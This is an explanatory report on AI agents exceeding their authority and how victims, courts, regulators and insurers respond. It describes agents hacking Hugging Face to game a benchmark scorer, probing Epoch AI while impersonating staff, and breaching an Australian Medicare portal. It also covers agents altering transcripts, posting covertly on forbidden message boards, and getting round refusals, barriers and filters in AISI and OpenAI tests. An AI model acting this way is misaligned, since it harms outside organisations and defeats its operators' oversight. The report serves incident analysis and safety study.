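### Changing explanations of the agents' aims

By 27 July, Hugging Face had retrieved some of the agents' own logs from an outside machine and inferred that the agents were trying to cheat on the test by stealing the solutions. OpenAI's report likewise describes agents that looked for solutions instead of solving the tasks.

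Investigators from two AI evaluation organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reached a different conclusion. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents already had a way to produce the answers, but their reasoning showed that they expected the automated scorer to reject improperly obtained answers, so they attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators understood, OpenAI had never put such a check in place.

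Platformer quotes Cotra as saying that most of the attacking agents had this aim, so some may have wanted the solutions. Hugging Face's theory was close to correct, and much better than a guess about criminals. But an agent that wants the solutions will search many of the same files as one that wants the scorer's code. The agents' reasoning showed that they expected a check that didn't exist, and OpenAI held the fullest record of that reasoning.

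In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach traces how Hugging Face revised its public account as the evidence improved. One correction, on 30 July, concerned the maintainers of ExploitGym, the test OpenAI was running, who had taken no part in OpenAI's use of it. Partial evidence can easily cast suspicion on a third party whose name appears in the files.

The transcripts have weaknesses too. They came from OpenAI, which had the most to lose and could remove non-public information from the published findings. However, Wijk and colleagues took no payment and say that the report notes any redactions important to their conclusions. There was so much material that they had to rely on AI models to read much of it. According to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*, they could not rule out that one of these models had lied to them. The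 agents had also altered small parts of some transcripts. Even so, the transcripts are far stronger evidence of purpose than anything available to Hugging Face on 16 July.

### The agents that probed Epoch AI

The research organisation Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. On 20 October 2026, about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's live website for administrators' credentials and private records of models' results on the test. The research company Trajectory Labs was running the agents to find out what they do when a task is impossible, so it had asked them for the official answers to FrontierMath problems that don't exist. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026) reports that Trajectory Labs repeatedly told the agents never to stop, but did not tell them to hack anything or impersonate anyone.

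After noticing the activity, Epoch opened an "agent hotline" through which the agents could write to its staff, and it set up a decoy address for them to query. Within three hours, it had received 36,411 requests at the decoy and 487 messages, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*. In some messages, agents posed as real Epoch employees, or as engineers and reviewers interested in the data.

A defender would normally take impersonation as a strong sign of a human fraudster. Here, agents impersonated others without being asked to by their operator, so impersonation is now less useful for telling a human fraudster from an agent acting without authorisation. Asking the agents was still worthwhile, as Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?* (2026) reports that the hotline helped the researchers understand what the agents were after. An agent that gives a false name may still reveal its aim by what it asks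 for.

Trajectory Labs discovered what had happened when it reread the agents' transcripts, and it told Epoch the next morning. This was much quicker than at Hugging Face, but the decisive evidence again came from the operator. Trajectory Labs identifies the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch says it has not independently verified this. Epoch's own records contain requests and messages, and different models could have sent very similar ones.

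Trajectory Labs has admitted to running experiments without consent. Epoch later agreed to take part in further tests, and Trajectory Labs suspended all of them on 2 November after more unauthorised behaviour.

### When a person directs the agents

In the GTG-1002 campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, a human attacker deliberately used agents. A group linked to China used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to explore and break into the systems of about 30 targets, according to a wiki entry, *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)*. The entry mainly covers a later case in which a single operator used two AI platforms against nine Mexican government bodies for about seven weeks.

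Like Hugging Face, a target of either campaign could have seen software exploring a network, collecting credentials and trying one approach after another. The attackers in these campaigns had picked their targets, but OpenAI's agents went to Hugging Face without anyone at OpenAI having picked it. They had inferred that it might hold material relevant to their test.

The victim's logs don't include the instruction that started the agent. Anthropic could disclose GTG-1002 because the group had used its product. In the Mexican case, the security company Gambit recovered the attacker's own materials. If attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, no AI company receives the instructions, and investigators may never find them.

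### Outages that people blamed on AI

The opposite mistake is to blame an agent or an attacker for an ordinary fault. Between 12 and 17 November 2026, failures hit Microsoft's email services, American air traffic, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple and an internal network of the US National Security Agency. Social media posts had already predicted a huge cyberattack for 17 November. Senator Josh Hawley told reporters that if it was all coincidence, it was "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world", according to *Tech outage wave reaches US government, Trump says all is 'fine'* (2026).

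On 16 November, the US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said on Fox News that AI was probably behind the outages. An unnamed person in the technology industry had suggested to him that AI tools that repair their own code were overwhelming older systems. Mullin was also 98% certain that there had been no cyberattack. Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026) reports that he based this on nobody having claimed responsibility and on officials having seen no suspicious traffic or "footprints" going in or out.

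These are good reasons to doubt that an intruder was responsible, but they don't support Mullin's explanation that an agent was. An agent working inside a company with the company's own credentials would leave no sign of entry from outside, but neither would a software bug. His evidence therefore doesn't change how likely an agent is relative to a bug, and bugs cause far more outages than agents are known to have caused.

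The organisations' own findings mostly point to such faults. Microsoft identified a bug from July, extra load after it rerouted some traffic, and a temporary shortage of server capacity. UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026) reports that Microsoft found no sign of a cyberattack or of interference by AI. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, Apple an internal update and the NSA routine maintenance, according to IBTimes UK's *'15 Days Until America Goes Dark'*. The Federal Aviation Administration traced its ground stop to a flood of data involving a router in Arkansas, but by 18 November it had not published the cause of the router's failure.

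The coincidence of outages is also smaller than it looked. IBTimes UK lists 13 faults, but four are based on users' reports to an outage-tracking website, and two of the banks concerned said their systems had been running normally. When people expect a disaster, they report and repeat small faults they would otherwise ignore. Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, describes the outages in 24 Канал's *Кібератаки, ШІ чи випадковість* as ordinary failures that happened to coincide.

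AI may still have played an indirect part. The US director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, linked the NSA fault to patches for a security flaw found with the help of AI. 24 Канал reports that Microsoft issued 1,400 security patches in October 2026, up from 170 a year earlier, and *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026) summarises specialists' concerns that companies cannot fix flaws safely at this pace. If so, the failures were maintenance accidents, caused by patches that people installed with authority. "AI caused the outage" could describe either such an accident or an agent deleting a production database.

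Suspicion persisted despite the explanations. After another outage on 22 November, *Who's minding the tolling bells?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, still described events that unfolded "as if there were extremely determined minds working in sync".

Experts can also briefly mistake an internal fault for an attack. When Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had a global outage in November 2025, its staff first suspected a massive attack. They then found that the company's own change to database permissions had doubled the size of a file, making it too large for its traffic software. Traffic was mostly back to normal about three hours after the failures began, according to Windows Report's *Cloudflare CEO Apologises After Major Outage; Says It Wasn’t a Cyberattack* (2025). Cloudflare could correct its theory quickly because the change had happened in its own systems,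 whereas Hugging Face had to wait for another company to examine its records.

### What intent still changes

The purpose behind an action matters more once the first response is over, partly because it helps a defender predict what will happen next. A thief may keep a stolen password for months and return when nobody is watching. A stray agent may stop when its operator ends the task, and many of the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack stopped when their runs terminated on 12 July. According to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI testing* (2026), Google says that its own agents, which entered three companies' systems during a test, stopped once they recognised that the systems were real.

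But a defender should not count on a stray agent to stop. Some of Trajectory Labs' agents returned to Epoch's real website after the company had moved the test to a copy. On 19 July, OpenAI agents in a separate run regained control of an internal system using key material that earlier agents had left behind. An agent's task helps a defender predict what it will look for more than when it will give up. A defender who knows that agents are looking for test data can guard that data first.

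Intent also affects deterrence. Fear of arrest or retaliation may deter a criminal gang or a government, but an agent faces neither. Its operator can face both, so a threat may still work if it reaches the right organisation, but a victim that misidentifies the attacker will threaten the wrong one. Schneier says that if the Hugging Face agents had come from a Chinese company, the result would have been an international crisis. The uncertainty could also help real attackers, since a government caught spying could claim that one of its AI agents had acted without authorisation.

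The greatest practical difference may be in repairing the damage. After a theft, a company has to assume the thief will keep and use everything he copied, but an agent's operator that admits responsibility can help with the clean-up. OpenAI told Hugging Face which credentials its agents had taken, arranged the removal of files from the outside account, and shut down the research models involved. Hugging Face still had to fix the flaws in its dataset software, because a criminal could have exploited them next.

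### Evidence that separates the cases

Few real logs fit both explanations equally well. Suppose the insurer's analyst notices that the account copied only the records of customers who appear in the database twice. She estimates that a stray agent would do this 30% of the time and an intruder 3% of the time. Her odds of an intruder fall from 4:1 to 0.4:1, since 4 × (0.03 / 0.30) = 0.4, which lowers the probability from 80% to about 29%. A ransom demand would sharply raise the odds of an intruder.

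The choice of files at Hugging Face was a clue of this kind. An ordinary thief with the same access would have had little reason to limit himself to five datasets connected with hacking tests, though a rival AI company might have wanted them. Hugging Face's theory of 27 July fits this choice of files. It correctly described an agent trying to cheat on a test, but was probably wrong about how the agent did so.

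In another case, outsiders identified stray agents from public traces. OpenAI agents with research tasks had left messages for each other on old wikis and abandoned websites, although the company had forbidden them to post anything. Investigators connected the sites through identical strings of data, similar usernames, timestamps and the same obscure research questions, such as one about cancer rates in Iowa. Some of the traffic came from addresses in Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI uses, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's rogue AI agents accessed more websites to communicate than originally believed*. Many other companies also use that cloud, so the addresses alone are weak evidence. The research questions are much stronger evidence, because an intruder has no obvious reason to ask about cancer in Iowa on a dozen forgotten websites.

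Such traces show more clearly who ran the agents than why the agents acted as they did. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* presents about 18,000 of these posts, whose writers identified themselves as OpenAI agents. Its investigators say the agents' reasoning, which OpenAI holds, would probably reveal much more about their motives.

Sometimes investigators can't tell from the traces who operated an agent. According to 444's *Egy AI-ágens most egy kanadai és egy amerikai kormányzati oldalt akart feltörni* (2026), the AI research company Transluce reported that agents had tried and failed to break into one Canadian and one American government website. Their methods resembled some that Transluce had earlier linked to OpenAI, but it could not tie the new attempts to OpenAI with enough certainty. OpenAI said it was examining the findings. Once a method becomes known,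 other agents and human attackers can use it too, so over time a resemblance becomes weaker evidence of who was responsible.

Victims depend on operators to keep records, search them and admit what they find in order to learn that an agent was responsible. OpenAI and Trajectory Labs eventually did all of this. Someone who runs an agent on a rented server may keep no records, or may never learn that it broke into anything. The victim would then have good reason to classify the incident as an unsolved cyberattack, and nobody would count it among the failures of AI agents.

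## Do the law, regulators and insurers care what the agent intended?

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. OpenAI found out in August, told the government on 10 September and apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. The company said its models "took actions we did not intend".

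How much that explanation helps OpenAI depends on the legal question. To convict someone of a computer crime, a prosecutor usually has to prove what a person intended or knew. Any duty to report the incident depends mostly on what happened to the data. A court deciding who pays for the damage would look at how careful the operator was and what any contracts say.

### The Medicare breach

OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine in an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of messages that the government released on 23 November, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to the Medicare portal. OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, that the agent had found a way to make the server carry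 out instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or deleted anything.

The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the agent had found a way around the blocks it met, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. His deputy, Richard Marles, said it had chosen to "scale the fence", though he called the impact relatively minor. Unlike the PocketOS agent, which had a valid token, this agent had no credential, so its action was unauthorised by any definition. A person who deliberately did the same would be an obvious suspect.

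### What a prosecutor has to prove

The main US law on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses" a protected computer without authorisation, or exceeds their authorised access, and obtains information. In practice, almost any computer connected to the internet is protected. The Act also punishes intentional damage to a computer. Reckless or accidental damage can be a crime too, but only if the person intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation.

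In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had not exceeded authorised access under the CFAA when he took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He had a valid login, but his department allowed such searches only for police work. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) summarises the ruling as meaning that a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from areas that are off-limits to them, such as restricted files. Using permitted information for an improper purpose is not enough.

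Van Buren had permission to run the search but no authority to run it for money, and the Court based its decision only on the permission. It would therefore be hard to apply this part of the Act to an agent that misuses data its account can already open, even if its operator had banned that use in writing. But the Court left open whether a written rule, without a technical barrier, can put part of a computer off-limits.

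The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 comes closer to testing authority. Access is unauthorised if the person isn't entitled to control that kind of access and doesn't have consent from someone who is. In a 1999 extradition case, the House of Lords held that an American Express employee's access was unauthorised when she opened customer accounts her employer hadn't assigned to her, even though the system let her in. But the Act's basic offence also requires that the person intended to gain access and knew at the time that it was unauthorised. Recklessness is enough for the more serious offence of impairing a computer, but the person must still know that the act is unauthorised.

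Australia's Criminal Code is similar. The offence that best fits the Medicare breach is unauthorised access to restricted data. To prove it, a prosecutor must show that a person intended to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised.

Such a person is hard to find at OpenAI. Whoever started the test wanted statistics, and nothing public suggests they knew the agent would enter a closed part of the portal. The agent got past a barrier, but it isn't a person, so a court can't convict it or treat its reasoning as an employee's intent.

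A prosecutor could try to convict the company instead. Under the Australian code, a court can find a company at fault if its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated an offence, or if it failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. The argument would then be about how OpenAI ran its tests, not what the AI agent was thinking. The case would still be difficult because the code attributes to a company the acts of its employees, officers and agents, and lawyers have always understood "agent" here to mean a person who acts for the company.

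A lack of intent protects an operator less as the operator learns more about its agents. Someone who tells an agent to get data by any means, or watches it break in and lets it carry on, can hardly claim the break-in was unintended. The Medicare breach happened nine days before the 27 June alert that OpenAI's staff investigated, and about three weeks before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. After those events, OpenAI would find the same breach harder to explain.

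The Australian government has set up a taskforce to consider whether anyone committed a crime and whether to involve the police, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The taskforce will also examine whether existing law is adequate for AI.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

So far, American courts have said the most about AI agents in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity. Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, with an optional assistant that can find and buy products for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its online store, then sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law. Customers had approved the assistant's shopping but Amazon had refused it, so the courts had to consider whose approval counts.

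An older case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), seemed to favour Amazon. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a website's owner can shut out another company even if users have given that company their passwords. Mondaq's *Authorized By The User, Blocked By The Platform* explains that Judge Maxine Chesney relied on this decision in March 2026 when she ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of Amazon's systems.

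The Ninth Circuit set that order aside on 4 August. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the court as the first federal appeals court to consider how such laws apply to AI agents. Comet's assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back navigation instructions. The user's browser then contacts Amazon, so the court concluded that the user accessed Amazon's computers and Perplexity did not. The opinion calls the assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026).

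The digital-rights group EFF, which filed a brief supporting Perplexity, points out that the AI's "intent" therefore made no difference to the result. The law firm ZwillGen reads the decision to mean that an AI agent isn't capable of intentionally accessing a computer under the Act.

The judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI", and they left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. Their reasoning also fits stray agents poorly. A Comet user who asks for something from Amazon wants the assistant to go there, but nobody asked OpenAI's agent to enter the closed part of the Medicare portal. OpenAI also built and ran the agent itself, so no separate customer could count as the one gaining access. A court might well find that OpenAI accessed the portal but that nobody did so intentionally.

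The ruling may also shift risk to customers. In comments published with McCarthy's post, law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue Perplexity's users, since the court treated them as the ones who accessed Amazon's computers. The court noted that Amazon could still regulate its users' access through its terms of service.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then turned to contract law. In an amended complaint of 21 September, it accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). Amazon had started blocking Meta's assistant Muse the previous evening, telling customers in a notice that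 access by an unauthorised agent violated the conditions of use they had agreed to.

At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). Such a claim avoids the problem of the agent's intent because it concerns what people did. By 1 December, the judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August ruling depended on Comet's design, so it might not protect a version in which Perplexity's servers contacted Amazon directly.

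### What triggers a duty to report

An organization can usually decide whether to report an incident without knowing why it happened. The three rules below cover personal data in the EU, companies listed on American stock markets, and American health records.

| Rule | What triggers it | Who reports, and when |
|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | A breach of security that leads to "accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration, unauthorised disclosure of, or access to, personal data" | The organisation responsible for the data tells its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware, unless a risk to people is unlikely. |
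| US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) disclosure rule | "An unauthorized occurrence" on or through a company's systems that "jeopardizes the confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of the systems or their information | The company discloses the incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. |
| US health privacy rules (HIPAA) | "Acquisition, access, use, or disclosure" of protected health information that the rules don't permit and that compromises its security or privacy | The hospital or health insurer tells the patients without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovery. |

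None of these definitions requires an attacker. The GDPR explicitly includes accidents, and the SEC explained when it adopted its rule that an accidental event can meet its definition. If a European car rental firm lost its customers' bookings, as PocketOS's customers did, it would have suffered a personal data breach whether a thief, an agent or an employee had deleted them.

The definitions differ in which effects they cover. An agent that wrongly deletes a penicillin allergy from a patient's record has altered personal data, so the GDPR would apply. The American health rule lists access, use and disclosure but not alteration, so a hospital might not have to report the same mistake if the agent was allowed to open the record.

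That rule has an exception that depends partly on state of mind. If a member of staff, or someone else acting under the hospital's authority, opens a record unintentionally, the hospital doesn't have to report it as long as the person acted in good faith and within their authority and nobody later misuses the information. Regulators wrote this exception with people in mind and didn't specify whether software can act in good faith.

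### Why these rules would have missed the Medicare breach

Australia would not have learned of the breach any sooner if it had adopted all three rules, because the portal held aggregate statistics, not personal information. According to an 18 September briefing for the responsible minister, Katy Gallagher, the breach had no regulatory implications.

These rules also place the duty to report to authorities or the public on the organisation that holds the data or runs the affected system, and that organisation can't report a breach it hasn't noticed. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at the October hearing that the breach might not have come to light without his company's email. OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August and waited at least 29 days before telling Services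 Australia, whereas a 72-hour deadline for the agent's operator would have given it three days.

Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had wanted to understand more facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff saw the breach as a technical matter to settle with technical counterparts. He called this a mistake and said OpenAI would now notify victims before it fully understood what happened. OpenAI reported a later break-in to the New South Wales government within 48 hours.

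The documents released in November show that the government was slow too. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for public tips about security flaws, and nobody at Services Australia read the message until the next afternoon. The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September, rated the impact as low, and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September, nine days after the email. Services Australia already had a poor record of handling breaches on time. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* reports that a national audit found the agency had processed only 27% of confirmed breaches within the required period between July 2019 and June 2025.

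The known extent of the problem has also grown. Marles first described the agents' contact with three other government websites, including the health institute's, as "entirely normal". By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state websites. It had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, and was spending over $500,000 a day reviewing old records to find more. The government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI says it would support.

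### Reporting duties for AI developers

Some laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, already require developers to report incidents, but mostly very serious ones. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. The deadline is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

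These incidents include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The Act counts harm as catastrophic only if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Based on what OpenAI has disclosed, the Medicare breach meets none of these conditions.

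California's Act describes harmful conduct by a model without deciding what the model intended. Its list of catastrophic risks includes a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

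- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

An agent that exposed the medical records of people in Europe could qualify because of their right to privacy, but one that read internal file names on a statistics website would not.

The US Federal Trade Commission is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, an official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026. The main law it enforces bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and the commission generally doesn't have to show that anyone meant to cause harm to prove either. A company that promised customers its agents would stay within set limits could therefore have broken the law if the promise was misleading, even if the company believed it.

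### Who pays for the damage

A victim who has no contract with the agent's operator would usually sue the operator for negligence. The victim would have to show that the operator owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused a loss that the law compensates. They wouldn't have to prove what the operator or the agent intended.

American courts sometimes describe reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

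B < P × L,

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the loss without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a network filter that keeps test agents away from outside websites costs $50,000 a year. Without it, there is a 5% chance each year that an agent breaks into another organisation and causes $2 million of damage. The expected loss is 0.05 × $2,000,000 = $100,000, so the operator should have paid for the filter. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes the filter always works. Courts rarely have such precise estimates, but each published incident makes it harder for an operator to argue that it reasonably thought P was close to zero.

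Even a careless operator may owe little compensation. Courts in many countries limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, such as staff time and lost sales, if nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. Whether deleted data counts as damaged property is disputed. The Australian government spent weeks of staff time on the Medicare breach, a kind of loss that can be hard to recover.

Blaming the agent is unlikely to work as a defence. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger relied on wrong information about fares from the airline's chatbot. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and awarded him about C$650 in damages. A California law in force since January 2026 bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm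 autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care.

The EU has gone further with a new product liability directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive does not cover the destruction of data used for professional purposes, so a business in PocketOS's position could not claim for its database.

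### Contracts and disclaimers

A business whose coding agent deletes its database will usually have a contract with the agent's supplier. Standard software terms commonly provide the service "as is", make the customer responsible for checking the results, exclude lost profits, and limit damages to the fees the customer paid over the previous year. Under that limit, a company that pays $200 a month could recover at most $2,400, even if the agent's mistake cost it $500,000. Large customers can negotiate higher limits. Courts may refuse to enforce a limit if the supplier was grossly negligent or caused the harm deliberately, but they would consider the conduct of the supplier's staff, not the agent's reasoning.

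These limits bind only the people who agreed to them. OpenAI could not use its customer terms to reduce a claim over the Medicare breach just because some Australian officials have ChatGPT accounts, since the breach had nothing to do with those accounts.

A website's terms can help its owner where hacking law does not. The Ninth Circuit ruled that the data company hiQ's copying of public LinkedIn profiles was not unauthorised access under the CFAA. A lower court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended in a judgment that included $500,000 in damages. Before enforcing such terms against an agent's operator, a court would first have to find that the operator accepted them. This is easier to show for an agent that logs in with a customer's account than for one that gets in through a flaw, as happened in Australia.

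### Insurance for damage by the insured's own agent

Whether a cyber policy covers damage by the policyholder's own agent depends on the policy's wording. These policies usually pay for specified events, and one of the most common is unauthorised access to the policyholder's systems. Access by a thief with a stolen token clearly qualifies, but if the policyholder's own agent deletes a database using a valid token, the insurer may argue that the access was authorised. Some policies also cover damage by authorised users who exceed their authority, which would help if the insurer accepts that an agent is a user.

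Many insurers offer separate cover for system failure, meaning an unplanned outage not caused by an attack. This suits an accidental deletion better, but the insurer may pay less than for an attack, or pay for lost income but not for recreating the data.

Intent matters more when an agent sends money to the wrong account. Companies often insure payments under a crime policy, which covers theft and fraud. The company may have a claim if an intruder tricks the agent into paying him, but if the agent misreads the account number, nobody has committed a crime and the policy may pay nothing for the same loss.

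A company whose agent harms someone else needs liability insurance, which covers claims by others. Insurers normally exclude deliberate wrongdoing, but this exclusion usually applies to the conduct of people, often senior managers, so an agent that breaks into another company during a legitimate task would not normally trigger it. Exclusions for AI are a greater concern. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. An insurer that adds one could refuse to cover damage caused by a language-model agent, regardless of why the agent caused it.

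Who carried out an attack can also determine whether the victim's insurance pays. Since 2023, the Lloyd's of London insurance market has required its insurers to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies. If the logs are consistent with both an attack by a foreign government and the actions of a company's stray agent, the uncertainty favors the victim, because the insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies. But if the policy covers only malicious attacks, the victim normally has to prove that one occurred, and the same logs may not be enough.

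## How often do capable agents exceed their authority?

An insurer that wants to price cover for damage by a company's own agent needs to know how often agents take unauthorised actions. Calculating that rate requires the number of runs, where a run is one attempt by an agent at one task, and the number of runs that contained a violation. Researchers who test agents know both numbers, but their tests differ from ordinary work. Companies that disclose incidents seldom say how many runs went well, and journalists usually have no way to find out. Nobody appears to have published a reliable rate for agents in ordinary business use.

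### Tests with the safeguards switched off

In July 2026, AISI asked agents to break into simulated company networks and retrieve protected data, and gave them access to the real internet so they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented several people to vouch for it. The project's maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

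Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but the rate differed widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). Five other models took none in a combined 44 runs. The runs also influenced each other. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts. AISI traces most of the actions to one sustained effort by a single agent, so a repeat of the test could easily produce a much higher or lower figure.

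According to OpenAI, AISI told the agents which networks they could attack and named several systems they could not, but did not tell them what they could use the internet for. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it had to go out of scope to solve the task. Willison finds the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given the open connection and the disabled filters. But some agents attacked outside targets even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI also could not have authorised an attack on somebody else's project, however loosely it had worded the prompt.

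In a test it reported in September 2026, AISI simulated the internet as well. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an out-of-scope supply-chain attack, which reaches its target by tampering with software the target uses, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still occasionally completed such an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, so vague instructions don't explain all of its violations.

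Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, while the two older models never did. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A company that leaves an agent working overnight with an automatic "continue" message could get the same result and a logged approval that no person gave.

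Astra received a summary of earlier failed attempts before it proposed the attack, according to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, so the 29.2% is not a rate for fresh tasks. Astra may also have noticed signs that its surroundings were simulated, which AISI considers the main limitation of the test. A model that suspects a simulation might attack more freely or behave better than usual, so the figure could be too high or too low.

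In both tests, AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block activity that looks like hacking. The public versions of these models run with such filters on, so a customer's agent would probably attack strangers far less often than the tests suggest. AISI has found no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. But these filters would be unlikely to stop an agent that issues a £4,000 refund or deletes a volume with a valid token. The tests therefore reveal little about how often a customer's agent would misuse access it already has.

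Another study tested agents that were closer to everyday tools. Researchers ran six of them for 14 days, with command-line access and memory that lasted between sessions. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports that agents disclosed social security numbers after someone changed a single verb in the request, and destroyed their own infrastructure to protect secrets. This appears to be the February 2026 study by researchers from MIT, Harvard and other universities. The researchers were trying to provoke failures, and six agents are too few to give a rate, but the results show that agents can exceed their authority without a hacking task.

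### OpenAI's measurements of GPT-6 Astra

A system card describes how a developer tested a new model and what faults it found. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes several tests of whether the model respects limits. The percentages in the table are shares of test runs. OpenAI measured the first three at each model's highest reasoning setting.

| What the agent did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
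|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal by a second model that reviews its commands | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way round a barrier such as an "access denied" message | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Followed improper instructions that it found on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused a harmful or unapproved outcome in workplace software | 18.8% | 3.4% |
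| The same, with rules on when to ask the user first | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The PocketOS agent's situation most resembles the second row, in which a barrier in the environment blocks the agent partway through a professional task. Astra looked for another way to complete the task in almost a fifth of these runs. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without outside controls that might have stopped the agent. Even so, the test provides much better evidence than anecdotes do that agents treat deliberate limits as ordinary errors.

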